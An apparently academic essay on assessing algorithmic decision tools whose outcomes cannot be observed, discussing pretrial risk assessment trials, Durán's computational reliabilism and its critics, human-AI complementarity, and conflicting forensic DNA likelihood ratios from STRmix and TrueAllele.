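Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failure to appear in court. These figures came from a policy simulation that had to fill in outcomes for detained defendants, so they depend on more than the comparison between judges. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues reported similar results in national data and suggested that judges treat noise as signal. Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse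 News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

These studies suggest that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. They do not establish that judges decide better with its advice, since judges may ignore it or follow it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with judges using the recommendation to deflect blame, because a release that ends in a violent rearrest harms a judge's reputation less if the tool recommended it. But *Man and Machine*, a literature review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

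### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the effect of the advice itself in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which does not. The researchers randomly chose which cases the judge would see the PSA for. Cash bail does not always mean jail, since some defendants pay it, so the missing outcome is what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

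The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a rearrest, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for someone whom the police would not have rearrested on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. The trial therefore cannot show how often the judge is wrong, with or without the PSA, but it can show the difference between the two error rates.

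Because the researchers assigned the PSA at random, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these defendants receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the judge gives correct signature bonds to more of them with the PSA, she must give unnecessary cash bail to correspondingly fewer:

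change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Suppose the PSA raises the number of correct signature bonds per 1,000 cases from 600 to 620 and the number of false negatives from 150 to 155. False positives must then fall by 20, so total errors fall by 15, or 1.5 percentage points. We can calculate this without knowing whether false positives fall from 50 to 30 or from 150 to 130. The argument requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw the PSA, because knowing might directly change their behaviour.

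Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests, from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases in disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

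Seeing the PSA moved the judge towards its recommendations by 5.6 points, but the study found no significant change in her error rate. Her overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at about 25% in both groups.

The researchers also compared the judge with the PSA deciding alone. The PSA did not set bail alone for any group in the trial, so they could calculate only bounds, which depend on how often the PSA and the judge disagree, as in the earlier example. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, would have done so too.

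This supports the judge over the PSA only if unnecessary bail (a false positive) is harmful enough. When the outcome is a new arrest for any crime, the data support the judge if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the overall comparison is ambiguous, so the paper's statement that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is a little too general.

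Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked when a judge should follow the PSA. They used a cautious rule that overrides her decision only if doing so reduces expected losses even in the worst case. Under this rule, she should follow the PSA only for defendants who have fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Even then, the worst-case error rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Other rules for acting on a range of possible accuracies might lead to different recommendations.

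### What bail itself changes

The Wisconsin trial calls a decision correct if it matches what the defendant would do on a signature bond. That leaves out whether cash bail would make any difference. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, sort defendants by what they would do under each decision:

| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
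| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A perfectly accurate risk score would rate "preventable" defendants, whom bail would keep from being rearrested, as equally dangerous as "hopeless" defendants, who would be rearrested either way. A judge could therefore rely on accurate predictions and still impose bail where it would not prevent a rearrest.

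Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because that would require seeing the same person under both decisions. Imai and colleagues avoid needing to know it by assuming that the losses assigned to the two outcomes can be added together. They then need only the chance of rearrest under each decision, not how often the two outcomes occur together in the same person.

To estimate those chances, they have to assume that no information missing from their data influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. The data come from a second PSA trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The assumption is more believable than usual here because Utah judges decide from written files without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' statements.

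Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA recommended, whereas those in Wisconsin were more lenient. The Utah judges imposed cash bail when the PSA advised against it in 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how the calculation weighs the outcomes. The more harm it assigns to cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA are rated better. The two trials also suggest that a court cannot apply another court's finding about whether to rely on the same tool, because the PSA corrects or aggravates different habits in different judges.

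### Rearrest and offending

These calculations all treat the outcomes of released defendants as known. A court that wants to prevent crime cares about offending, but it usually observes only arrests. Some people offend without getting caught, and the police arrest some who have not offended. In the 2024 preprint of the Wisconsin study, Ben-Michael and colleagues often describe the outcome as committing a crime, but in the published version they define errors in terms of rearrest, which is closer to what the data record.

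Worst-case bounds can account for this problem too. Suppose the original example concerned offending instead of missed court dates, and arrest records were wrong about up to 35 of the 700 released defendants. The tool could then have been right about as few as 525 of them or as many as 595. Its overall accuracy would lie between 52.5% and 89.5%, instead of 56% and 86%.

One option is to predict failure to appear, which the court itself records. This works where the law makes appearance the only consideration, as in the jurisdiction that *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) studied. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) likewise describes New York City judges as basing release on whether they predict the defendant will appear. Predicting failure to appear does not help a court that must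 also consider public safety, and a defendant may miss a court date only because they forgot.

Another reply is to count only violent offences, on the grounds that police have less discretion over arrests in these cases. That seems reasonable, but it leaves much less data. New violent criminal activity occurred in 5% of the Wisconsin cases, compared with 25% for new criminal activity of any kind.

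Randomisation also offers some protection, since police should treat the two groups of defendants alike. If the judge made the same decisions in both groups, faulty arrest records would not create a difference between them on average. But faulty records could still distort the comparison if the tool changed whom she released. For instance, releasing more people from heavily policed neighbourhoods could raise rearrests even if offending did not rise.

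The protection is weaker still when researchers compare the judge with the tool alone. The PSA predicts largely from criminal history, which also depends on whom the police arrested in the past. If police watch some people more closely than others, the same bias can enter both the prediction and the outcome used to check it, making the tool look better at predicting crime than it is.

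## Computational reliabilism: trusting an output because the system is reliable

A judge who will never learn whether a detained defendant would have returned to court can still ask whether the risk assessment tool usually predicts this correctly. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on this kind of reliability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version of the view, process reliabilism, in 1979. On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. For example, most people are justified in believing what they see in good light, although few could explain how the eye works.

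Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable and its owner still has it tomorrow, the next cup will probably be good too.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A simulation can run through so many steps that no human could inspect them all, a condition that philosophers call epistemic opacity. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost nothing that a large simulation told them. Durán and Formanek argue that they are justified in believing it if the simulation is a reliable process, which they can judge from outside. They name four sources of reliability, the first of which combines verification and validation. The sources differ in how much they depend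 on somebody having observed the truth:

| Source | What researchers do | Known outcomes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check that the program solves its equations correctly | No |
| Validation | Compare the results with measurements | Yes |
| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built models give the same result | No |
| History of successes and failures | Reuse techniques that worked and drop those that failed | Yes, in earlier projects |
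| Expert knowledge | Choose assumptions and judge whether results are plausible | Yes, in the experts' earlier experience |

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other areas connected by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, although the second simulation's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher. Durán and Formanek consider the agreement a good reason to believe the timing. However, both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those could have skewed both results.

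Durán and Formanek rate expert knowledge as a rather weak basis for considering a system reliable, and verification and validation as stronger ones. They note that climate scientists have to depend largely on expertise because data for validation are scarce. The case for a system's reliability therefore rests more on expert knowledge when there are fewer observations to check the system against.

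### From simulations to medical AI

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result without seeing how the algorithm reached it, but that this does not by itself justify treating the patient accordingly. The doctor still has to consider what would be best for the patient.

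Durán (2026) presents the current version of the theory in *Beyond Transparency*. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. For a system to be reliable, people must have designed, coded and maintained it in line with reliability indicators, which Durán sorts into three types.

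Indicators of technical performance include accuracy, error rates, sound handling of data and tolerance of new conditions. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation, lacked several of these. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

Indicators of scientific practice concern whether a system uses accepted theories and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, which searches biomedical data for possible treatments, used known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that proposes a drug from data analysis alone, and argues that researchers should not believe its proposal until they have related it to other knowledge about the disease and run clinical trials.

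The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viral infections such as shingles. The team behind the proposal accepted that this limited the conditions under which BenevolentAI was reliable. Durán thinks no single indicator can guarantee reliability, but he offers no method for weighing indicators that conflict.

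### Track record and propensity

"Reliable" can refer to a frequency or a propensity. A system is reliable in the frequency sense when most of the outputs it has actually produced are true, and in the propensity sense when it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever arise. Durán favours the propensity sense, following the philosopher William Alston, but says the distinction is unproblematic for the purposes of his chapter.

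The distinction between frequency and propensity matters more when outcomes are missing. If a system has translated 1,000 letters, it got some share of them right, even if nobody has checked. But when doctors have withdrawn life support from comatose patients, predictions about those patients have no outcomes to count. A claim about propensity still covers these patients, because it concerns what would have happened.

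Propensity also suits a new system. After one prediction, the system has been right either 0% or 100% of the time, while its design and tests may give good reason to expect about 90%.

The disadvantage is that claims about propensity are harder to refute. A tool with a 90% propensity to be right will still get 8 or fewer of 10 cases right about a quarter of the time, so its defenders can dismiss a few mistakes as bad luck. Durán accepts that persistent failures would eventually make a system unreliable. But if nobody sees the failures, no track record can count against the claim, and the case for reliability rests entirely on the other indicators.

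### The face classifier

Durán's main example of an unreliable system is a neural network that looks very accurate. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used just over 1,850 photos, of which about 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions. The rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network used facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth, and Wu and Zhang reported an AUC of 0.954.

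Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. An AUC of 0.954 means that in 95.4% of pairs containing one photo from each group, the network gives the "criminal" photo the higher score. The share of correct classifications also depends on the cut-off, the score above which the network labels a face "criminal". If the cut-off were so high that the network labelled every face "non-criminal", the AUC would still be 0.954, but only 61% of the classifications would be correct.

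Even so, the network separated the two groups of photos well. To check that it had not just memorised them, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. This suggests that the original groups differed in some way, but not necessarily in criminality. For example, if the two groups of photos had come from different kinds of source, the network might have learned to recognise the source, and random labels would have removed that clue too.

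Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network's verdicts, however accurate it is. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network includes no theory or evidence about either. He adds that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and that Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions from a mistaken account of how the planets move. He also doesn't think Wu and Zhang could justify a verdict by revealing which facial features produced it, because that would use the network's own workings as evidence for its result.

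The argument that nobody should believe these verdicts is hard to reconcile with reliabilism, even though its conclusion is easy to accept. If the network could tell criminals from other people wherever it was used, Goldman's theory would count its verdicts as justified, even without a theory of crime. The comparison with Ptolemy has the same problem. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's system to predict where Mars would appear was usually right, so a reliabilist should say that the prediction was justified even though the astronomer's beliefs about the planet's motion were not.

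The disagreement is about what indicators are for. If they are evidence that a system is usually right, the missing theory is a reason to doubt, as Durán himself does, that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos. But they may instead be part of what reliability is, in which case a system could almost always be right and still be unreliable because its makers ignored criminology. Durán avoids taking a position on how indicators confer reliability. Treating them as evidence is easier to defend, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write of "defeasible evidence", which is evidence that later findings can override. But evidence helps only people who have it, so a user who needs indicators to decide whether to rely on a system is already partway to evidentialism.

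### The generality problem

Every output belongs to many classes, and a system may be reliable for some of them but not others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the relevant class the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it a standard objection to process reliabilism in 1998.

Suppose the face classifier correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. The police use it in a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It flags 95 of the criminals but also 495 of the 9,900 other residents, so only 95 of its 590 "criminal" verdicts are right.

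| Class of verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All verdicts on the original photos | 95% |
| "Criminal" verdicts on the original photos | 93% |
| All verdicts in the town | 95% |
| "Criminal" verdicts in the town | 16% |

When the network calls a particular resident a criminal, that verdict belongs both to the class of all its verdicts, which are right 95% of the time, and to the class of its "criminal" verdicts, which are right 16% of the time. The class could be narrower still, such as "criminal" verdicts on women over 60. The narrowest possible class contains only this one verdict, so its reliability is either 0% or 100%, and the standard becomes outcome-graded reliance again.

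Durán acknowledges that systems may be only locally reliable. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark its recommendations often differed from the judgement of local doctors. This disagreement shows that the system did not fit local practice, but not whether the system or the doctors were right more often.

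Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, adds a rule for changing conditions. A facial recognition system may be reliable only for uncovered faces. If travellers start wearing surgical masks, border officers should suspend their belief that the system is reliable until travellers stop wearing them or engineers adapt the system. The officers need not conclude that it was never reliable. The rule is sensible, but officers can apply it only if they know that masks affect the system's reliability, which researchers learn by comparing its answers with people's real identities. When the right answers can't be observed, researchers can't identify such conditions by looking at where the errors cluster.

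Ferrario and colleagues define the class by the task, the AI system and the procedure a person uses to consult it. That helps, but a task such as classifying skin lesions still includes easier and harder kinds of lesion. In practice, a user would do best to take the narrowest class for which there is good evidence, which in the town example means using the 16% figure. But the relevant class then depends on what the user knows, and reliabilism was supposed to make justification independent of that.

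### How indicators earn their standing

A feature of a system indicates reliability only if reliable systems have it more often than unreliable ones do. In an invented example, a regulator establishes the accuracy of 200 diagnostic tools and finds that 100 are reliable and 100 are not. Earlier, 80 of the reliable tools and 40 of the unreliable ones had passed an audit. If a new tool has an even chance of being reliable and then passes the same audit, the chance rises to

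80 / (80 + 40) = 67%

If 80 of the unreliable tools had passed as well, the audit would leave the chance at 50%. The regulator can tell these situations apart only because it learned which tools were reliable by comparing their outputs with known answers.

Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do require this indirectly. A researcher may believe a simulation's result because the simulation is reliable, but if she says a verification procedure shows that the simulation is reliable, she must give reasons for trusting the procedure. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where this chain of reasons ends.

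The chain of justification can sometimes end in a mathematical proof, which can establish that a program calculates a formula correctly but not that the formula describes the world. Showing that the formula describes the world usually requires observed outcomes, perhaps for other systems or in another field. Forensic laboratories, for instance, test DNA software on samples whose contributors they know. Borrowing indicators from other systems or fields is risky, and Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has succeeded in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.

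Knowledge from other sources can still reveal a problem that accuracy figures do not. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted the risks facing patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care patients had received, which differed according to their medical backgrounds. Doctors had assumed that the predictions were based on the same care for everyone. The data could not show what would have happened to asthmatic patients under ordinary care, but the doctors could still object to the predictions because of what they knew about asthma from elsewhere.

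Debate among experts is a weaker safeguard when they cannot test their opinions. The researchers who argued about baricitinib could run further laboratory tests. Experts who can never test their opinions may agree for reasons unrelated to whether those opinions are true, and their agreement would still count as evidence that the system is reliable.

### Rare but grave errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who once favoured reliabilism for computational science, objected in a 2020 talk that a system can lose its claim to reliability through a single error, if the error is bad enough, even when its success rate barely changes. He calls such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán gives the example of a facial recognition system that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then places an innocent person at a crime scene.

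An Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer too small to hold it. The software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but nobody had adequately checked it against the new rocket's flight path.

Durán replies that grave errors occur when indicators are inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes four conditions for deciding whether an error should change anyone's assessment of a system:

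- **Bad luck.** If someone reruns the system under similar conditions and the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it does not recur, it may have been a random fault that leaves the system's reliability intact.
- **Changed conditions.** If a system fails outside the conditions that made it reliable, users should suspend their assessment until those conditions return, as with the masks.
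- **Better indicators.** A person may keep using an indicator until a better one undermines it. Someone who judged the face classifier by its facial measurements would have to give that up in favour of indicators based on theories of crime.
- **Social scrutiny.** The relevant community should debate outputs and may override the other indicators.

The last condition addresses the case of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had thought to check for this, but a doctor who reviewed her medical history could have found the mistake.

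A reviewer objected to the rerun test because nobody could sensibly relaunch Ariane 5 to see whether it failed again. Durán answers that the rocket is better treated as a case of an incorrect indicator. More generally, a faulty program may make the same mistake every time, so rerunning it can expose a systematic error only to someone who already knows the output is wrong. Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognise grave errors. It often can when a rocket fails or a suspect is misidentified, but an error that nobody notices will not trigger a rerun or a debate.

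Social scrutiny can work earlier, and Durán recommends it for critical outputs, such as a report that a patient is seeking drugs illegitimately. A hospital could require a doctor to review every such report before anyone acts on it, without knowing which reports are wrong. Patients the system missed would be much harder to find, because no report would prompt a review.

Testing beforehand gives only limited assurance against rare grave errors. If a system makes no grave errors in 1,000 independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its grave error rate is still about 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, it would make about 300 grave errors in 100,000 uses.

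Durán concedes that his conditions probably will not cover every case, but thinks Humphreys demands more certainty than any theory of justification can provide. Durán is right that one terrible mistake doesn't show that a system is usually wrong, but a system that is usually right may still be bad to use. Suppose one facial recognition system makes 20 errors in 10,000 cases, and each error wastes an hour of police time. Another makes only 5 errors in 10,000 cases, but one of them sends an innocent person to prison. The second is more reliable, yet a police force could reasonably prefer the first. Humphreys' examples are more convincing as an argument against using reliability alone to decide whether to act.

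### Reliability without accountability

Inkeri Koskinen raises a different objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work they cannot check. On a widely accepted view, this requires trust as well as reliance, and only agents who can answer for what they do can appropriately be trusted. An AI system cannot answer for what it does, so if it is also too opaque for any human to vouch for its results, scientists depend on something they cannot appropriately trust. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede likewise argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically novel.

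Ferrario and colleagues include accountability and incentives among their social indicators. They treat accountability as evidence of reliability, because people who have to answer for a system's errors are more likely to find and correct them. This only partly answers Koskinen, who treats accountability as a condition of trust rather than a sign of accuracy. A system could be highly reliable even if nobody were accountable for it.

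Scientists also rely on thermometers, which cannot be held accountable, but a manufacturer can explain how a thermometer works and take responsibility for a faulty one. The developers of an opaque AI system can take responsibility for how they tested it, even if they cannot explain an individual output. That may be enough when the tests used known answers from similar cases. Without such answers, users have more reason to want someone accountable, because errors will not become apparent on their own, but accountability is also harder to enforce, because nobody can show that an error occurred.

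### Human-AI teams as an indicator

Ferrario and colleagues propose an additional indicator for decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. A team achieves complementarity if it makes fewer or less serious errors than either the person or the AI would alone. If L is the average loss from errors on a set of cases, then

complementarity is achieved if L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

They argue that past complementarity is evidence that the team's way of working is reliable, which could give a patient or regulator a reason to accept the team's later decisions. They call complementarity's role "evidential rather than constitutive" because a team can be reliable without it. For example, a person who always defers to an AI that never makes a mistake will always be right, but their team cannot outperform the AI.

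A team can also achieve complementarity without being very reliable. A team that gets 45% of cases wrong achieves it if the person alone would get 50% wrong and the AI alone 48%. Anyone who can calculate complementarity already has the team's error rate, which measures reliability more directly. Complementarity does give a reason to keep both the person and the AI, but teams often don't achieve it. A meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, found that teams on average did not outperform the better of the human and the AI.

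Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that complementarity cannot be measured at the moment of decision, because measuring it requires ground truth. However, part of the measurement can be done with ground truth for fewer cases. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 scans show a fracture, and the doctor makes the final decision. They disagree on 120 scans. When they agree, she keeps the shared answer, so the doctor, the AI and the team are either all right or all wrong.

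| | Errors on the 120 disagreements | Errors on the 880 agreements | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| AI alone | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Team | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The hospital can establish complementarity by checking only the 120 disagreements, or estimate it from a random sample of them. Without checking any scans, it could rule complementarity out if the doctor had adopted the AI's answer every time they disagreed, but it could not establish it. But checking only the disagreements would miss the 30 errors that the doctor and the AI share. If there were 300 shared errors instead of 30, the team would still achieve complementarity, even though it would be wrong about a third of the scans.

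## Two DNA programs that disagree about one sample

Laboratories have tested forensic DNA software on thousands of mixtures with known contributors, so it has been tested against more known answers than most systems whose individual outputs nobody can check. Yet when two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same sample in a United States federal case, their results differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

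Both programs do probabilistic genotyping, which means estimating how strongly a DNA sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. They are statistical modelling software, not models that learn from examples. Their core algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples possible explanations under equations that people wrote, although laboratories fit some of the settings to their own test data. A guide for judges, the Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, calls the algorithm "a type of machine learning", though that description doesn't fit how it works. The programs matter here because courts rely on an output that has no observable true value.

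### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories examine DNA at about 20 locations, called loci. At each locus a person has two alleles, or variants, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. If a sample from a gun handle has four alleles at one locus, at least two people left DNA on it, but the chart does not show which alleles came from the same person. When the sample contains only a few cells, some alleles fail to appear (drop-out) and stray ones appear (drop-in).

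The analysis has three steps:

1. The analyst estimates how many people contributed and chooses other settings, such as the height below which the program ignores a peak.
2. The program proposes combinations of alleles for the contributors and calculates how well each combination explains the peaks.
3. The program compares two hypotheses, that the suspect was one of the contributors and that an unknown person was there in his place.

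The result is a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(peaks | suspect contributed) / P(peaks | suspect did not contribute)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not, and a ratio of 1/1,000 means the reverse. The ratio is not the probability that he contributed, which also depends on the other evidence.

The ratio depends on quantities that nobody can observe for the sample in question. In an invented example, a sample from one person shows a single peak at one locus, for allele 14, which accounts for 10% of the alleles in the population. The suspect has alleles 14 and 16, so if the DNA is his, the 16 must have dropped out. If d is the chance that an allele drops out, and there are no stray alleles, then

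LR = d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)]

Here 0.01 is the share of the population with two copies of allele 14, and 0.18 is the share with one copy. If d is 50%, the ratio is 4.8 and the peak counts in favour of the suspect being the source. If d is 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.1 and the same peak counts against it.

The program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci together, so small differences build up. Two programs that differed by a factor of 1.7 at each of 21 loci would end up almost 70,000 times apart.

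### The drug package

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes the federal case. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the sample. TrueAllele's ratio for the same hypothesis ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

Both results favoured excluding the defendant, but the difference could matter to a jury. Suppose the other evidence makes a juror 90% sure that the defendant's DNA is in the sample, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 24 leaves a probability of 27%, while dividing them by 1.2 million leaves about 1 chance in 133,000.

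Thompson traced the gap, locus by locus, to differences in the programs' modelling, in their estimates of how much DNA each person contributed, and in the threshold for ignoring faint peaks. He also criticised TrueAllele for using an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci. He concluded more broadly that such analysis "rests on a lattice of contestable assumptions".

TrueAllele's manufacturer, Cybergenetics, disputes much of this. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) argue that the programs "qualitatively agreed" because both supported exclusion. Mark Perlin is the company's chief executive, and Thompson learned of the case as a consultant for the prosecution. Perlin and his co-authors report that the sample came from a drug package, that the laboratory tested it at the defendant's request, and that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because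 of the DNA evidence.

Their main explanation for the gap is that the programs used different amounts of data. Laboratories measure the height of a peak in relative fluorescence units (rfu). With a threshold of 40 rfu, STRmix used 24 peaks, from 14 of the 21 loci. TrueAllele models the noise instead of applying a threshold, and used 210 peaks from all 21. When Perlin and colleagues ran STRmix again with other thresholds, its ratio changed enormously:

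| Threshold | Peaks STRmix used | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |

This is good evidence that the threshold accounts for much of the gap. It also shows that changing one setting can change a program's ratio by a factor of about nine million, more than the difference between the two programs. The vendor's summary that more data yielded more information is only roughly right, because lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu weakened the exclusion.

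The experiment does not show which threshold is best. That depends on whether the faint peaks came from DNA or from noise. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, set their thresholds ten standard deviations above the average noise, which gave values of 35 to 65 rfu for different dyes. At 10 rfu, a program includes peaks that this rule would discard. If some of those peaks were noise, STRmix and TrueAllele could agree because the same noise had distorted both results.

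### A number with no true value

The package either carried the defendant's DNA or did not, even if nobody can establish which. But *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), concludes that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio". Analysts assign a ratio based on particular data, models and assumptions rather than measuring it. Even conclusive proof that the defendant's DNA was absent would show only that both programs were right to favour that conclusion, not whether 24 or 1.2 million was the right number.

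Both programs could be right, each given its own assumptions. But that is little help to a juror, who has to decide how much weight to give the evidence and would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

### Testing ratios together

Nobody can check a single ratio against a true value, but laboratories can test many ratios together. They mix DNA from people whose profiles they know, then use the program to compute ratios for people who contributed and people who did not. In Durán's terms, success in these tests is a reliability indicator.

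The simplest check is whether contributors receive ratios above 1 and non-contributors ratios below 1. A stricter check uses a mathematical bound, which says that a non-contributor should receive a ratio of x or more at most one time in x. To see why, consider all the possible sets of peaks that would produce a ratio of at least x. Each of them is at least x times as probable if the person contributed as if he did not. Their probabilities if he contributed cannot add up to more than 1, so their probabilities if he did not cannot add up to more than 1/x:

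P(LR ≥ x | non-contributor) ≤ 1/x

By the same reasoning, a true contributor should receive a ratio of 1/x or less at most one time in x.

In *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin (US v. Mills)*, Perlin (2023) uses this bound to argue in a murder case that strong ratios must have small error rates. But the bound holds only if the probabilities in the ratio are correct. A program that underestimates drop-out, for example, could exclude true contributors far more often than its ratios imply. In the Mills case, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 1 over 72.8 million for a minor contributor to the DNA on a gun, with an "exact" error rate of 1 in 152 billion. The program calculated that rate from its own probability distribution, so any mistake in the model would also affect the error rate.

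Known mixtures provide an independent check, but checking large ratios takes many tests. Suppose a program gives a suspect a ratio of ten million. By the bound, at most one non-contributor in ten million should get a ratio that large. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a laboratory would need about three times that many tests, as with rare grave errors. That means about 30 million independent tests on non-contributors without a single ratio of ten million or more.

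Computers can compare one mixture with millions of profiles, so the number is not absurd. *Transforming “inconclusive” results into informative DNA evidence* (Perlin, Legler and colleagues, 2025) describes a million ratios calculated from 100 genotypes and 10,000 reference profiles. However, these ratios are not independent tests. If a program misreads a certain kind of sample, comparing the same few samples with more people may never reveal the error.

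Exclusions are even harder to test, because a laboratory can't generate true contributors by searching a database. Each contributor's DNA has to be in the mixture. Supporting a ratio of 1 over 1.2 million in this way would take about 3.6 million tests of true contributors.

### What the comparisons found

Riman, Iyer and Vallone of NIST compared STRmix with EuroForMix, an open-source program, on 428 mixtures of DNA from two to four people. They gave both programs the same peaks and ran 1,257 tests on contributors and 1,257 on non-contributors.

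| | STRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors with a ratio above 1 | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Non-contributors with a ratio below 1 | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| The same, for four-person mixtures only | 97.2% | 68.1% |
| Largest ratio for a non-contributor | 587 | 167 |

The largest errors are compatible with the bound, which would allow about two non-contributors in 1,257 to receive a ratio of 587 or more, and about seven to receive 167 or more. But even if the tests were independent, finding no larger ratio in 1,257 of them would show only that larger ratios occur in fewer than about 1 in 420 tests. The tests therefore directly support ratios in the hundreds, but not in the millions.

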